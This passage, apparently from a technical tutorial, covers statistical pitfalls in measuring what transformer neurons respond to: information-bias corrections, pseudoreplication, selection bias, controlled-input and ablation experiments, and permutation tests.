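| Neuron | True value | Raw | Miller–Madow | Minus shuffled |
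|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at random half the time | 0 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Fires at random 1% of the time | 0 | 0.024 | −0.026 | 0 |
| Fires only in the first half of the positions | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.640 |

Miller–Madow overcorrects the second neuron because its firings are too rare for the formula to hold. Both methods overcorrect the third neuron, which always fires at some positions and never at others. Its firing frequencies therefore contain no sampling error, and its raw value is already right. Shuffling adds variation that the original data did not have.

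Panzeri and Treves deal with such cases by counting only the responses that can occur for each stimulus. The error in nats is then

[ΣR̃ₛ − R̃ − (k − 1)]/(2N)

where R̃ₛ is the number of responses possible for stimulus s, and R̃ is the number possible overall. For the third neuron, each of the 2,048 positions allows one response, so the formula gives (2,048 − 2 − 2,047)/40,960, which is practically zero.

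Nobody knows which responses are possible. A token that occurs once shows only one response, so counting the observed responses would treat it as free of error, even though such tokens cause the most error. Panzeri and Treves estimate the missing responses with a Bayesian method. In a simulation with 16 stimuli and 16 response levels, this method needed about 16 trials per stimulus, compared with roughly 100 for shuffling and 256 for no correction at the same precision.

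Sheintuch and colleagues keep the shuffling but scale it. They assume that the error in the real data is a fixed fraction of the shuffled information, whatever the sample size, and estimate the fraction by repeating the measurement on part of the data:

I_true = I_full − S_full × (I_part − I_full)/(S_part − S_full)

Here I is the raw information and S is the average shuffled information. If the raw value falls from 0.14 to 0.12 and the shuffled value from 0.10 to 0.05 when the sample doubles, the fraction is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The estimate is then 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10, whereas plain subtraction gives 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. In simulated place cells, scaled shuffling came within 10% of the true value with less than 6 minutes of data, while plain subtraction was still 14% too low after 20 minutes.

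Ince and colleagues describe a related method that needs no shuffling. The main part of the error doubles when the sample is halved, so one can measure the information on all, half and a quarter of the data, then extrapolate to estimate its value for an unlimited sample.

These corrections are unnecessary when the only question is whether an effect exists. Ince and colleagues recommend using the raw value in that case, because corrections add variability and make a real effect harder to detect.

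### Measuring on new data

Checking against held-out data requires fewer assumptions. A researcher computes each token's average activation from one set of texts and uses those averages to predict activations in another. The score is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations in the new texts.

Chance differences between tokens cannot inflate this score, but errors in the averages lower it. With four occurrences of each token in the first set, a neuron that does not respond to tokens scores about −25%, and a neuron for which tokens explain 20% of the variance scores about zero. The score therefore measures how well these particular averages predict new activations, and understates the share of variance that tokens explain.

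A researcher can estimate the share of a neuron's variance explained by tokens by comparing two halves of the data. For each token, the researcher subtracts the overall average from the token's average in each half and multiplies the two differences. Chance errors in the halves are unrelated, so the products average to the true variance between tokens. The method works only for tokens that occur in both halves.

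Using separate test data also works for mutual information. Panzeri and Treves discuss a method that trains a small network to guess the stimulus from a neuron's response, then measures the information in its guesses on the test data. They think the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the network loses some of the information.

### When N overstates the evidence

All of these formulas treat the N observations as independent, but positions in the same sequence share a topic, a style and much of their context. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found that 12% of its papers treated related observations as independent. Another 36% may have done so but gave too little detail to be sure. A common form of the mistake, described in *Analyzing Clustered Data*, is to count every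 neuron as a separate observation when many neurons come from each of a few mice. The equivalent mistake with text is to count every token as a separate observation when the tokens come from only a few documents.

The design effect measures how much this matters. For sequences of m tokens, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between a neuron's activations at two places in the same sequence. With 100 sequences of 64 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15. The 6,400 observations are then worth about 6,400/4.15, or 1,540. A correlation too small to notice on a plot removes three quarters of the evidence.

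This figure applies to the neuron's overall average and to comparisons between whole sequences, such as computer code against ordinary prose, but not to comparisons within sequences. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, worked out the difference for medical trials in which patients at the same hospital resemble each other. If every hospital has the same mix of the two groups being compared, the design effect is 1 − ρ, which is below one, because differences between hospitals affect both groups equally and cancel out.

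Positions can be compared within sequences, because every full-length sequence contains every position once. If observations from the same sequence have a correlation of 0.05, the 6,400 observations give this comparison about the same precision as 6,700 independent ones, provided that the analysis accounts for differences between sequences.

Tokens can fall anywhere between these extremes. A word like "the" is spread evenly over most texts, while "patients" occurs many times in a few of them. In Vierron and Giraudeau's examples with ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 0.91 when the groups are spread almost evenly across hospitals, 1.48 when they are spread unevenly, and 4.28 when each hospital has only one group.

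Tokens also explain more variance by chance when their occurrences are spread unevenly across sequences. Suppose again that each of 500 tokens occurs four times, but all four occurrences are in the same sequence. If activations within a sequence have a correlation of 0.5, as they might for a neuron that responds to topic, tokens explain about 62% of the variance instead of 25%. Epsilon-squared is still 50%, because it removes only the part that independent observations would produce.

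Ordinary shuffling fails here too, because it scatters activations from one sequence over all the others. A cyclic shift is better because it keeps neighbouring activations together. It shifts all the activations in a sequence by the same random number of positions and wraps the end round to the beginning. Sheintuch and colleagues used cyclic shifts for this reason when identifying place cells, and found that they labelled more cells as tuned to place when they used ordinary shuffling.

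### The same context many times

In a causal model, a neuron's activation at the first position depends only on the first token. If a thousand inputs begin with the same start token, the neuron has the same activation at the first position in all of them. These thousand values amount to one observation, so their agreement is not evidence of a reliable response.

Adding more inputs of the same kind does not reduce this error. Suppose the neuron does not respond to position, and its activation on the start token is a typical value from its usual range. That value will still differ from the neuron's average, and it occurs at the same position in every sequence. In a model with 16 positions, this makes position appear to explain about 6% of the variance, whether there are a hundred inputs or a million.

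Later positions have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a model that reads five digits, 10,000 random inputs provide at most 10 different observations at position 1, 100 at position 2 and 1,000 at position 3. Nearly all the observations are different only at the last position. The evidence about early positions, where researchers often look for positional neurons, is therefore much weaker than 10,000 different observations would provide.

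Stock phrases repeat the same context many times in ordinary text. If 590 of 1,000 children's stories open with "Once upon a time", a neuron has the same activation on "upon" in all 590, so the variance within the token is zero. The small-sample correction in ε² hardly changes the result, because it treats the 590 occurrences as independent. The data contain only one context for "upon", so they can't show how the neuron would respond to it in another.

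Repeated contexts are still relevant when describing the dataset, because real stories repeat their openings. The amount of evidence about the neuron should be reported as the number of different prefixes (the current token and everything before it) in the sample at each position or for each token.

### Choosing the best neuron

Even a measure that is right on average is too high for a neuron chosen because it scored highest. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. If none of them responds to tokens, they vary independently, and the sample again has 500 token types and 2,000 observations, the average η² is 25%, but the highest is likely to be about 31%. The ε² correction lowers that neuron's score only to 8%, although the true value is zero.

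*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the general problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, but when researchers sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones appear to become more active. This can happen without any real change because some of those neurons were quiet only by chance.

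If a researcher tries several hundred labels and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be too high, just as it is when a researcher picks the highest-scoring neuron from many. The same happens when a researcher tries several thresholds, layers or groups of spellings and keeps the best result.

Splitting the data corrects this. In the GPT-2 example, the researcher picks the best neuron using one set of 2,000 observations and measures it on another 2,000. Chance differences in the second set did not affect the choice, so the average ε² there is zero. A neuron for which tokens really explain 50% of the variance would score close to 50% in both sets.

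The raw η² in the second set would still average 25%, so splitting the data does not replace the correction for small samples. The two sets must also contain different documents. If an article is split between them, both sets contain the same topic, and if both contain stories that open with "Once upon a time", an identical activation will appear to confirm the result. Splitting leaves half as much data for each step. Swapping the two sets and repeating the procedure makes up for some of this loss and shows whether both sets lead to the same neuron.

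### Top-activating examples

Labelling a neuron from its top-activating inputs is also a form of selection, and it can mislead even when done carefully, because those inputs cover a tiny part of the neuron's activation range. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many findings in the field still depend on small sets of examples, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

The neuron in the earlier example outputs 10 on a rare token and 1 at many other places. Its twenty strongest activations would all be on that token, so someone who looked only at those could conclude that the neuron responds to nothing else, although only 2% of its firings are on that token. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues that researchers should assign concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron.

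*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that ask people to judge a neuron's description by the inputs that activate the neuron most, because this test ignores weaker activations and doesn't measure sensitivity. The paper instead measures the correlation between description and activation over all inputs.

Repeated contexts can make a list of top examples even less informative. If a neuron's highest activation in a set of children's stories is on "time" in "Once upon a time", the top twenty examples may all be copies of the same observation. Removing repeated prefixes before ranking the examples avoids this.

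To correct a label based on top examples, the researcher has to choose the label in one half of the data and then measure its precision and sensitivity over the full range of activations in the other half. Splitting the data is not enough on its own, because the twenty strongest activations in the second half would also be on the rare token.

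## Direct tests with chosen inputs, weights and ablation

When a token and a position always occur together, no calculation on the recorded activations can separate their effects on a neuron. A researcher who can run the model can choose inputs where the two occur apart, and one who has the weights can sometimes work out the neuron's response with very little text. Ablation, which means switching the neuron off, instead tests whether the model needs it.

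### Running every possible input

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The task has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so after training the model on 30% of them, the researchers could record its 512 neurons on the full set.

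The model gives its answer at the equals sign, where the current token and position never change. They therefore explain none of a neuron's variance there, and all of it counts as context. The numbers in first and second place are better factors, because they let us test whether a 7 affects the neuron in the same way in both places. Every pair of numbers occurs exactly once, so the shares of variance for the two numbers and their interaction add up to 100%, with no sampling error.

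Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the same task with a divisor of 59, which has 3,481 possible pairs. They describe the input to a first-layer neuron as the sum of two waves:

cos(2πfa/59 + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/59 + φ₂)

Here a and b are the two numbers, f is the number of cycles each wave completes between 0 and 59, and φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves. If the two shifts are equal, a number has the same effect in either position, so swapping the numbers never changes the activation. Otherwise, a number's effect depends on its position. A complete check takes 1,711 swaps, one for each pair of different numbers.

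The variance shares cannot replace this check because they do not depend on the shifts. Each number explains 50% of the variance in the neuron's input. After a ReLU with no bias, each number explains about 38% and the interaction 23%.

Among transformer neurons with the same f, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance, as expected if the shifts were equal. A network without attention that received the two numbers through separate inputs needed four dimensions, as it would if the shifts were unrelated. The transformers' neurons therefore respond to a number in nearly the same way in either position.

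Researchers can disagree about which formula describes a neuron even when they have its activation for every input. Nanda and colleagues fitted most neurons with formulas that multiply waves in a and b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a sum of single waves, with no products, is enough to describe first-layer neurons. The ReLU may account for part of this difference, because the earlier work fitted the activations after it and the later work fitted the inputs to it.

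*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that listing an MLP's outputs for all inputs shows what it computes but not how. A stricter test is to derive a formula from theory and compare it with the whole grid. *Assign and Add* (2026) did this for one neuron and found a near-perfect match.

Even the full grid cannot separate the equals sign from position 3, because the sign stands there in all 12,769 inputs.

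### Balanced inputs for a language model

In GPT-2, testing each token once at every position takes about 51 million runs if the surrounding text stays fixed. If the text can vary, it takes far fewer, because each run can test 1,024 token-position pairs.

Such inputs can be built by shuffling the vocabulary separately for each position. The first input consists of the first token from each shuffled list, the second input consists of the second token from each, and so on. After about 50,000 runs, every token has appeared exactly once at every position. Tokens then explain only about 0.1% of the variance by chance, since each one occurs 1,024 times.

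One pass gives a single activation for each combination of token and position, so it cannot separate the effect of their interaction from the effect of context. A second pass with new shuffles can separate them, except at position 1, where there is no earlier context and the second pass only repeats the same activations.

### Swapping or moving the first token

A cheaper test starts from an ordinary text and changes one thing. Suppose a neuron fires on "The" at position 1, the only place where "The" occurs in the data. Four accounts of the neuron predict different results:

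| Place recorded | Responds to "The" | Responds to position 1 | Needs both | Responds to an attention output from one kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" at position 1 | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Another token at position 1 | Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| "The" at position 7 of a normal text | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The seventh "The" in a row | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |

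The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains nothing from other tokens. A neuron might respond to this unmixed output rather than to the position itself.

In a model with position embeddings, a researcher can be more precise by editing either the token embedding or the position embedding before the model adds them together. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel did this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) to find the cause of the attention sink, the large share of attention that many heads give to the first position regardless of the text. They used 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position an average of 56% of their attention.

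| Change to GPT-2 small | Share of the sink that remains |
|---|---|
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Give position 1 the position embedding of position 2 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 17.5% |
| Skip every MLP block | 50.3% |

The position embedding is responsible, and the first token's identity hardly matters. The same edits can test a neuron if we measure its activation instead of attention.

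In larger models with rotary encoding, the balance between token and position varies from model to model, as it did for massive activations. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, swapped the start token with the token at position 16 and counted the heads that gave each position more than 30% of the available attention on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of heads still passed this threshold for position 1, and 43% now passed it for position 16. In Mistral 7B, the figures were 17% and 64%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) put an end-of-text token at chosen positions in otherwise identical text and also found that both token and position matter. It divides the attention each position receives by the number of positions that can attend to it, because early tokens can receive attention from more positions.

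Swap tests can also give different results on the same model. Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token of Llama 3.2 1B with a random uncommon token, and the sink at the first position almost disappeared. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the start token from the same model, and 79% of heads still had a sink at the first position, compared with 90% before. Nearly all of the loss was in the first two layers. The two studies measured the sink differently, and the choice of replacement token may matter too. Removing a token also shifts every later token one position earlier. A swap test should therefore use many replacement tokens and keep the input length fixed.

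The unmixed-output account has good support in these larger models. Kiya and colleagues forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. This produced a sink there in all five models they tested, though the one in Mistral was weak. They also ran inputs made of one token repeated 64 times. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position, and putting a different token near the start confined them to the positions before it.

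*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies one first-layer neuron in Llama 2 that perfectly separates the first token from later ones, and a few "sink neurons" in the next layer that write massive values into the hidden state. On ordinary text, a sink neuron looks positional. But it also fires late in a long run of the same word, because almost all attention then goes to copies of that word. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 opening tokens and 500 copies of "the", 98% of it goes to the copies. Ordinary text is unlikely to reveal this because it rarely contains such runs.

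### Position counted in words

"Position" in these tests means the number of tokens from the start of the input, but a model may also track other counts. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda looked for a count of words in GPT-2 small. Each input began with the same prefix of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random English words, each one to three tokens long, so the third word could end anywhere from three to nine tokens after the prefix.

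Nanda trained a probe on the hidden state after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict the word's place among the seven words. The test inputs used words absent from the training inputs. Even among tokens at the same position, the predictions followed the true word number, clearly for the first few words but much less well for later ones. The hidden state therefore seems to contain a word count as well as a token count.

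This quick experiment did not balance token position. If all three word lengths are equally likely, 73% of the words that end four tokens after the prefix are the second word, 24% the third and 3% the fourth. A probe that knew only the token position would be right 73% of the time on these words, so overall accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects anything more. Leading spaces are another problem. A word whose last token starts with a space has only one token, and at a given position such a word is more likely to be a later one.

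Nanda suggests a cleaner comparison between two four-token sequences. One has a three-token word followed by a one-token word, and the other has words of one, two and one tokens. The fourth token is a one-token word in both, but it is the second word in one sequence and the third in the other. A neuron whose activation on that token differs between the two sequences, over many choices of words, cannot be responding only to token position or to the leading space.

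A neuron that tracks the number of words so far can look irregular if we count tokens instead. Suppose a neuron fires only on the last token of the third word, and we record it over the first 20 tokens after the prefix. Token position explains about 15% of its variance, while which word has just ended explains all of it. Nanda's probe read the whole hidden state, so it doesn't show whether any single neuron behaves this way or whether the model uses the count of words.

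### Inputs the model was not trained on

The main objection to chosen inputs is that they may be unlike anything in the training data. For instance, to separate the equals sign from position 3 in the addition model, a researcher would have to put the sign at position 1. That combination of embeddings never occurred in training, so the neuron's response to it was never trained. The result would correctly describe the weights but might have nothing to do with how the model adds.

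In a language model, random text also changes the attention output **a** and the standard deviation s, so a neuron may stop activating for reasons unrelated to the current token or its position.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Ruscio and colleagues measured how far attention scores in Llama depend on absolute position, and got 0.012 on natural text and 0.011 to 0.013 on random tokens. Song and Zhong also found that the position parts of hidden states kept their structure on random tokens. But these are averages over many heads or whole hidden states, so an individual neuron could still behave differently. The objection is stronger for repeated tokens, which Yona and colleagues studied because they make models produce unrelated text, so a neuron recorded on them is part of a malfunctioning model.

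Kiya and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tokens are unlike natural language. Their other experiment uses ordinary Wikipedia text and finds the same unmixed output when a token is forced to attend only to itself. This requires editing the model, which the repeated-token experiment does not, so neither objection applies to both experiments.

How serious the objection is depends on which inputs the claim covers. Prose with different opening words is a fair test of the claim that a neuron fires at position 1 in English prose, but random tokens are not. A claim about what the weights compute should hold on unusual inputs too.

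### Wilam's calibrated profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, offers a more systematic answer, which is to generate the inputs but make them resemble real ones in stated ways. Researchers usually either write a few templates, which fix everything around the target, or collect real passages, which control nothing. Wilam's method sits between the two. It measures how neurons respond to a "construct" of the Python programming language, such as the for loop, in six steps:

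1. List what can vary around the construct, such as names, nesting, length and nearby code, and measure how common each option is in a reference collection (here, 253,398 Python files). Draw every prompt at those rates and log each draw.
2. Generate three sets of prompts. Set A contains the construct in its proper role. Set B contains the same token in other roles, such as "for" inside a comment, a string or a name. Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.
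3. Record each neuron at the construct's first token, and subtract its average over set B from its average over set A. This removes what the token does by itself.
4. Express the difference in units of the neuron's ordinary spread, meaning its standard deviation over set C at the same kind of position.
5. Draw sets A and B again, with the same basic code shapes but new names and surroundings, to see how much the results change.
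6. Run nine checks before interpreting anything.

Suppose a neuron averages 1.5 on for loops and 0.5 on "for" elsewhere. Its score is the difference, 1, divided by its ordinary spread. A spread of 0.5 gives a score of 2, which is a large response, while a spread of 10 gives only 0.1. Dividing by the spread allows scores across all constructs to be compared between neurons with different scales.

Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small. It has 147,456 neurons, and each draw contained 720 prompts per set for each of 188 constructs. The checks gave these results:

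| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the two draws | Median cosine similarity of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts needed | Median of 56 out of 720 |
| Sensitivity to prompt length | Over 5% of neurons affected for eight constructs, out of 31 tested |
| Sensitivity to the mix of logged factors | Changing the mix moves the scores 2.34 times as far as a new draw (median) |
| Accuracy of the stated intervals | Too narrow for 33 constructs |
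| Match between the code around A and B | Outside the planned limit for all eight constructs tested |
| Scores after shuffling the A and B labels | Real scores are 10.7 times the shuffled 95th percentile (median) |
| Scores from comparing two halves of one set | Real scores are 12.8 times the 95th percentile (median) |
| Effect of setting a minimum spread | Negligible |

Only the shuffling and half-set checks can rule out using the method on a model, and OpenCoder passed both for all 31 constructs tested. The other seven checks limit the conclusions. For example, the code around "for" differed between sets A and B, so the scores for loops partly reflect the surrounding code.

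For 184 of the 188 constructs, changing the proportions of names, lengths and surroundings changed the scores more than drawing new prompts did. A neuron's response to a construct therefore has no single value that holds for all code, which is the best argument for stating the input distribution.

### How the baseline changes which neurons stand out

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Wilam sorts positions into 20 kinds, by four classes of token (such as keywords and names) and five equal parts of the prompt, and measures each neuron's ordinary spread separately for each kind. A neuron might have a spread of 0.25 at keywords late in a prompt but 2.5 over all positions. A difference of 1 between sets A and B would then be 4 times the first spread but 0.4 times the second.

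For each construct, Wilam lists the 5% of neurons with the largest scores. With coarser baselines, the lists shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the originals, depending on which distinctions Wilam dropped. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs compared, this overlap was lower than the overlap between lists from two draws of prompts. Dropping the class of token changed the lists more than dropping the position in the prompt.

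These lists also show that neither the token nor the role is enough to predict a neuron's response. Python's for loops and list comprehensions use the same token, "for", but share only about a quarter of their listed neurons. An indented "for" and an unindented one, which are different tokens with the same role, share about half. Two random lists would share 5%.

The method cannot find positional neurons. Sets A and B have the token at the same kinds of positions, so a response that depends only on position cancels out in the subtraction. To test the "The" neuron, set A could have texts with "The" at position 1, and set B could have the same texts with another sentence in front. The difference would reflect both the change in position and the added context, with the token held fixed. The unit of spread would have to be calculated from all positions together, because a baseline measured only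 at position 1 would remove much of the positional effect the test is meant to measure.

Wilam's prompts only partly address the objection about unfamiliar inputs. They follow the frequencies of real code, but random draws combine unrelated names, and Wilam has not compared the results with those from real code. The reference collection is not OpenCoder's training data, which its developers did not release. The results also come from one language and one model, which is larger than the small transformers covered here, so the figures for changing the baseline may not apply to GPT-2 small.

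### Reading a neuron's response from its weights

A first-layer neuron's input is (**w**·**e** + **w**·**p** + **w**·**a**)/s + b. The token term **w**·**e** and the position term **w**·**p** can be computed from the weights alone, but the attention term **w**·**a** cannot. Correlations in text therefore don't affect the measurement of the first two terms.

Suppose the token term has a standard deviation of 2 over the vocabulary, weighted by how common each token is, and the position term has a standard deviation of 0.5 over positions. If we ignore attention and treat s as constant, the token explains 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance in the neuron's input, and position explains 6%. These shares apply to inputs in which tokens and positions are independent, so the openings of real texts don't skew them.

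Layer normalisation prevents a clean split because s depends on all three parts. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, had to deal with this in GPT-2 small, which also normalises the embeddings before the first attention layer. At a given position, the length of the summed token and position embeddings varies by about 20% in either direction, depending on the token. A position term that equals 2 for a typical token could therefore range from about 1.7 to 2.5.

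Gibson's approximation estimates the length of the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding from their separate lengths. This is possible because the two are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities below 0.15. For example, if perpendicular embeddings have lengths of 3 and 4, their sum has a length of 5. With a cosine similarity of 0.15, the length is 5.35, only 7% more. For the six attention heads that Gibson studied, the approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different places.

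Ran-Milo and colleagues measured how well the first layer of the same model preserves a position's contribution. They passed each position embedding through the first MLP alone, then compared the result with the change the embedding makes when a token is present. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 1. When they included layer normalisation and attention, the similarity at position 1 fell to 0.76. The position embedding alone therefore predicts position 1's contribution well, but not exactly.

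### Gibson's neurons from one calibration text

The attention term is harder to compute from the model's weights because it depends on the whole preceding text. Gibson splits each attention weight into two factors, one that depends on the earlier token's position and one that depends on which token it is. The head multiplies these factors, then divides by a total so that the attention weights sum to one. Only this total depends on the rest of the text.

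For six of the twelve first-layer heads, the total is fairly stable from one text to another. These heads spread their attention over many earlier tokens and depend only weakly on what the tokens are, so unusual tokens tend to average out. Gibson therefore measured the totals on one "calibration text" and reused them for all others. The six heads' contribution to a neuron then becomes a simple sum over the earlier tokens:

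contribution = Σᵢ (weight of position i) × (effect of token i on the neuron)

The second factor comes from the model's weights and the fixed totals, so Gibson could compute it for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on more text. For this calculation, Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and placed it halfway through the model's 1,024 positions. Gibson then selected at least 100 neurons that some tokens affect strongly and looked at those tokens.

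For example, the tokens that raise neuron 704's input most include "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC", and those that lower it most include "favor", "color", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English in the surrounding text. It did not fire on the calibration text, so its strongest activations there could not have suggested this label. In ordinary data, its response would fall in the context remainder, because the same current token, such as "the", can appear in both kinds of English.

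Gibson tested the approximation by comparing it with the six heads' actual contribution on 1,000 web texts, again putting "the" at each position being measured. The median correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It did worse on texts with unusual numbers of common words such as "the" and "of". For a neuron that responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the contribution on the Bible. A calibration text from the same domain should reduce this error, but it also makes the result depend more on the choice of data.

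These figures cover only the input from six heads, so they don't measure how well the method predicts the neuron's full activation. The method also applies only to the first layer. Gibson left out models with rotary encoding because a head in such a model could favour one token over another at some distances and do the opposite at others, which would make it impossible to separate the position and token parts.

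### What ablation adds

Ablation tests whether the model uses a neuron by replacing the neuron's activation and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. The replacement is usually zero or, as in Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments, the neuron's average activation. This choice can change the result. If a neuron always outputs 5, replacing its activation with the average does nothing, while replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers may rely on.

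A useful ablation also needs a comparison group. For the 16 constructs where this was possible, Wilam set each construct's listed neurons to zero and compared the damage with that from random sets of the same size, at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. In the model at the end of its main training, removing the listed neurons raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set did. The listed neurons did more damage than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but more than every one of 320 random sets for only 8, because a few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily. Each list contained over 7,000 neurons, so the experiment can't show whether any single neuron matters.

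Ablation cannot show what a neuron responds to. When Wilam repeated the experiment with lists based on a single baseline for all positions, the median damage rose to 0.73 nats, but the greater damage does not make these lists better. Wilam attributes it to neurons whose activations are large only because of position, since removing large activations does more damage whatever causes them.

Ablating the sink neurons found by Yona and colleagues has the same limit. Setting these neurons to zero sharply reduced the massive values on the first token, which confirms that the neurons help produce those values. But the result would have been the same whether the neurons responded to the start token, to position 1 or to an unmixed attention output. Only the inputs with repeated tokens could distinguish the last explanation from the other two.

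The places where ablation makes predictions worse may also differ from the places where the neuron responds. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 at every position, but a later layer uses that output only when the current token is "The". Replacing the 3 with zero harms predictions only after "The", so the neuron looks like a token detector even though its activation never changes. Recording the activation would reveal the mistake.

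### When other neurons compensate

A small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a neuron doesn't matter, because the neuron may have a near duplicate, as single-token neurons in GPT-2 often do. Suppose two duplicates each raise the score of the correct next token by 7, and without them that token would tie with its only serious competitor. Removing either duplicate raises the prediction error by only 0.0009 nats, because the correct token still has a probability of 99.9%. Removing both raises the error by 0.69 nats, an effect that testing the neurons one at a time would miss.

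Ablating a neuron can also change how later neurons fire. If the ablated neuron normally keeps a later neuron silent by lowering its input, the later neuron will start to fire after the ablation and may make up for part of the missing output.

Layer normalisation can compensate for an ablation even if no other neuron changes. Suppose the hidden state has two perpendicular parts with lengths of 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. After scaling to a length of 1, the first part has a length of 0.6. If ablation removes the second part, the first part's scaled length rises to 1, so later layers receive a stronger signal from it.

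Recording the other neurons with and without the ablation shows whether their activations change. If ablating suspected duplicates together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, they compensate for each other. This is easier to test in one-layer models because all the neurons receive their input before any of them adds to the hidden state, so ablating one cannot change another's activation. The addition model of Nanda and colleagues also has no layer normalisation, so one neuron can compensate for another only through overlap between their outputs.

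## Significance tests for a claimed response

Moving a token or ablating a neuron nearly always changes something, but the change may be no larger than chance would produce. A transformer always gives the same activation for the same input, so the chance variation comes from the choice of texts. A significance test estimates how often a neuron that does not respond to a property would show a result at least as strong as the observed one. This frequency is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

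### Building a permutation test

A permutation test estimates the p-value by shuffling the data to break any link between activations and labels. Ronald Fisher pioneered the method in the 1930s. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* recommends permutation tests for data that may not meet the assumptions of standard tests, such as a normal distribution.

Suppose a neuron outputs 5, 4 and 3 on three occurrences of "the", and 2, 1 and 0 on three other tokens. The test has four steps:

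1. Choose a measure. Here it is the average activation on "the" minus the average on the other tokens, or 4 − 1 = 3.
2. Shuffle the six activations among the six places.
3. Compute the measure again.
4. Repeat, and count how many shuffles match or beat the observed value.

There are 20 ways to divide six activations into two groups of three, and only the original one gives a difference of 3 or more. The p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

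Larger datasets have too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw B random shuffles. If b of them match or beat the observed value, then

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the original arrangement. If the neuron does not respond to "the", the original is no more likely than any of the shuffles to give the highest value. With 999 shuffles, the original gives the highest value by chance one time in 1,000, which matches the formula's result when b is 0.

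*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) warns against the more obvious formula, b/B. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, this formula would accept 9.5% of results that are due to chance alone. It can also give a p-value of zero, which passes any correction for multiple tests. In the paper's example, a researcher runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. The same procedure applied to the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would give about 37 such p-values.

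*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact under certain conditions, mainly that no shuffle repeats another or the original. Random draws sometimes repeat, which makes the p-value slightly too high and false positives slightly less likely.

The test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the neuron does not respond to the label, every shuffled arrangement was as likely as the real one. Whether this holds depends on what the researcher shuffles.

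### Choosing what to shuffle

Each kind of shuffle keeps some links in the data and breaks others. A small p-value is evidence only about the links it breaks.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays linked | What a small p-value is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Activations over all places | Nothing | No association at all |
| Whole sequences of activations | Activations with their positions and neighbours | Activations that depend only on position |
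| Activations by rotation within each sequence | Activations with their neighbours | No alignment between labels and activations |
| Activations among occurrences of one token | Activations with that token | No difference between positions for that token |
| Activations among places at one position | Activations with that position | No difference between tokens at that position |

Shuffling over all places wrongly treats neighbouring tokens as independent. Brain-scan researchers have the same problem, because successive scans of one person resemble each other. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that they therefore shuffle each person's scans as one block instead of shuffling scans individually.

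The equivalent for text is to exchange whole sequences, pairing all the activations from one text with the tokens of another. This works well for testing tokens, but it cannot test position. It swaps the activation at position 1 of one text with the activation at position 1 of another, so the average at every position stays the same. All B shuffles therefore match the observed value, and the p-value is (B + 1)/(B + 1) = 1, even for a neuron that fires only at position 1.

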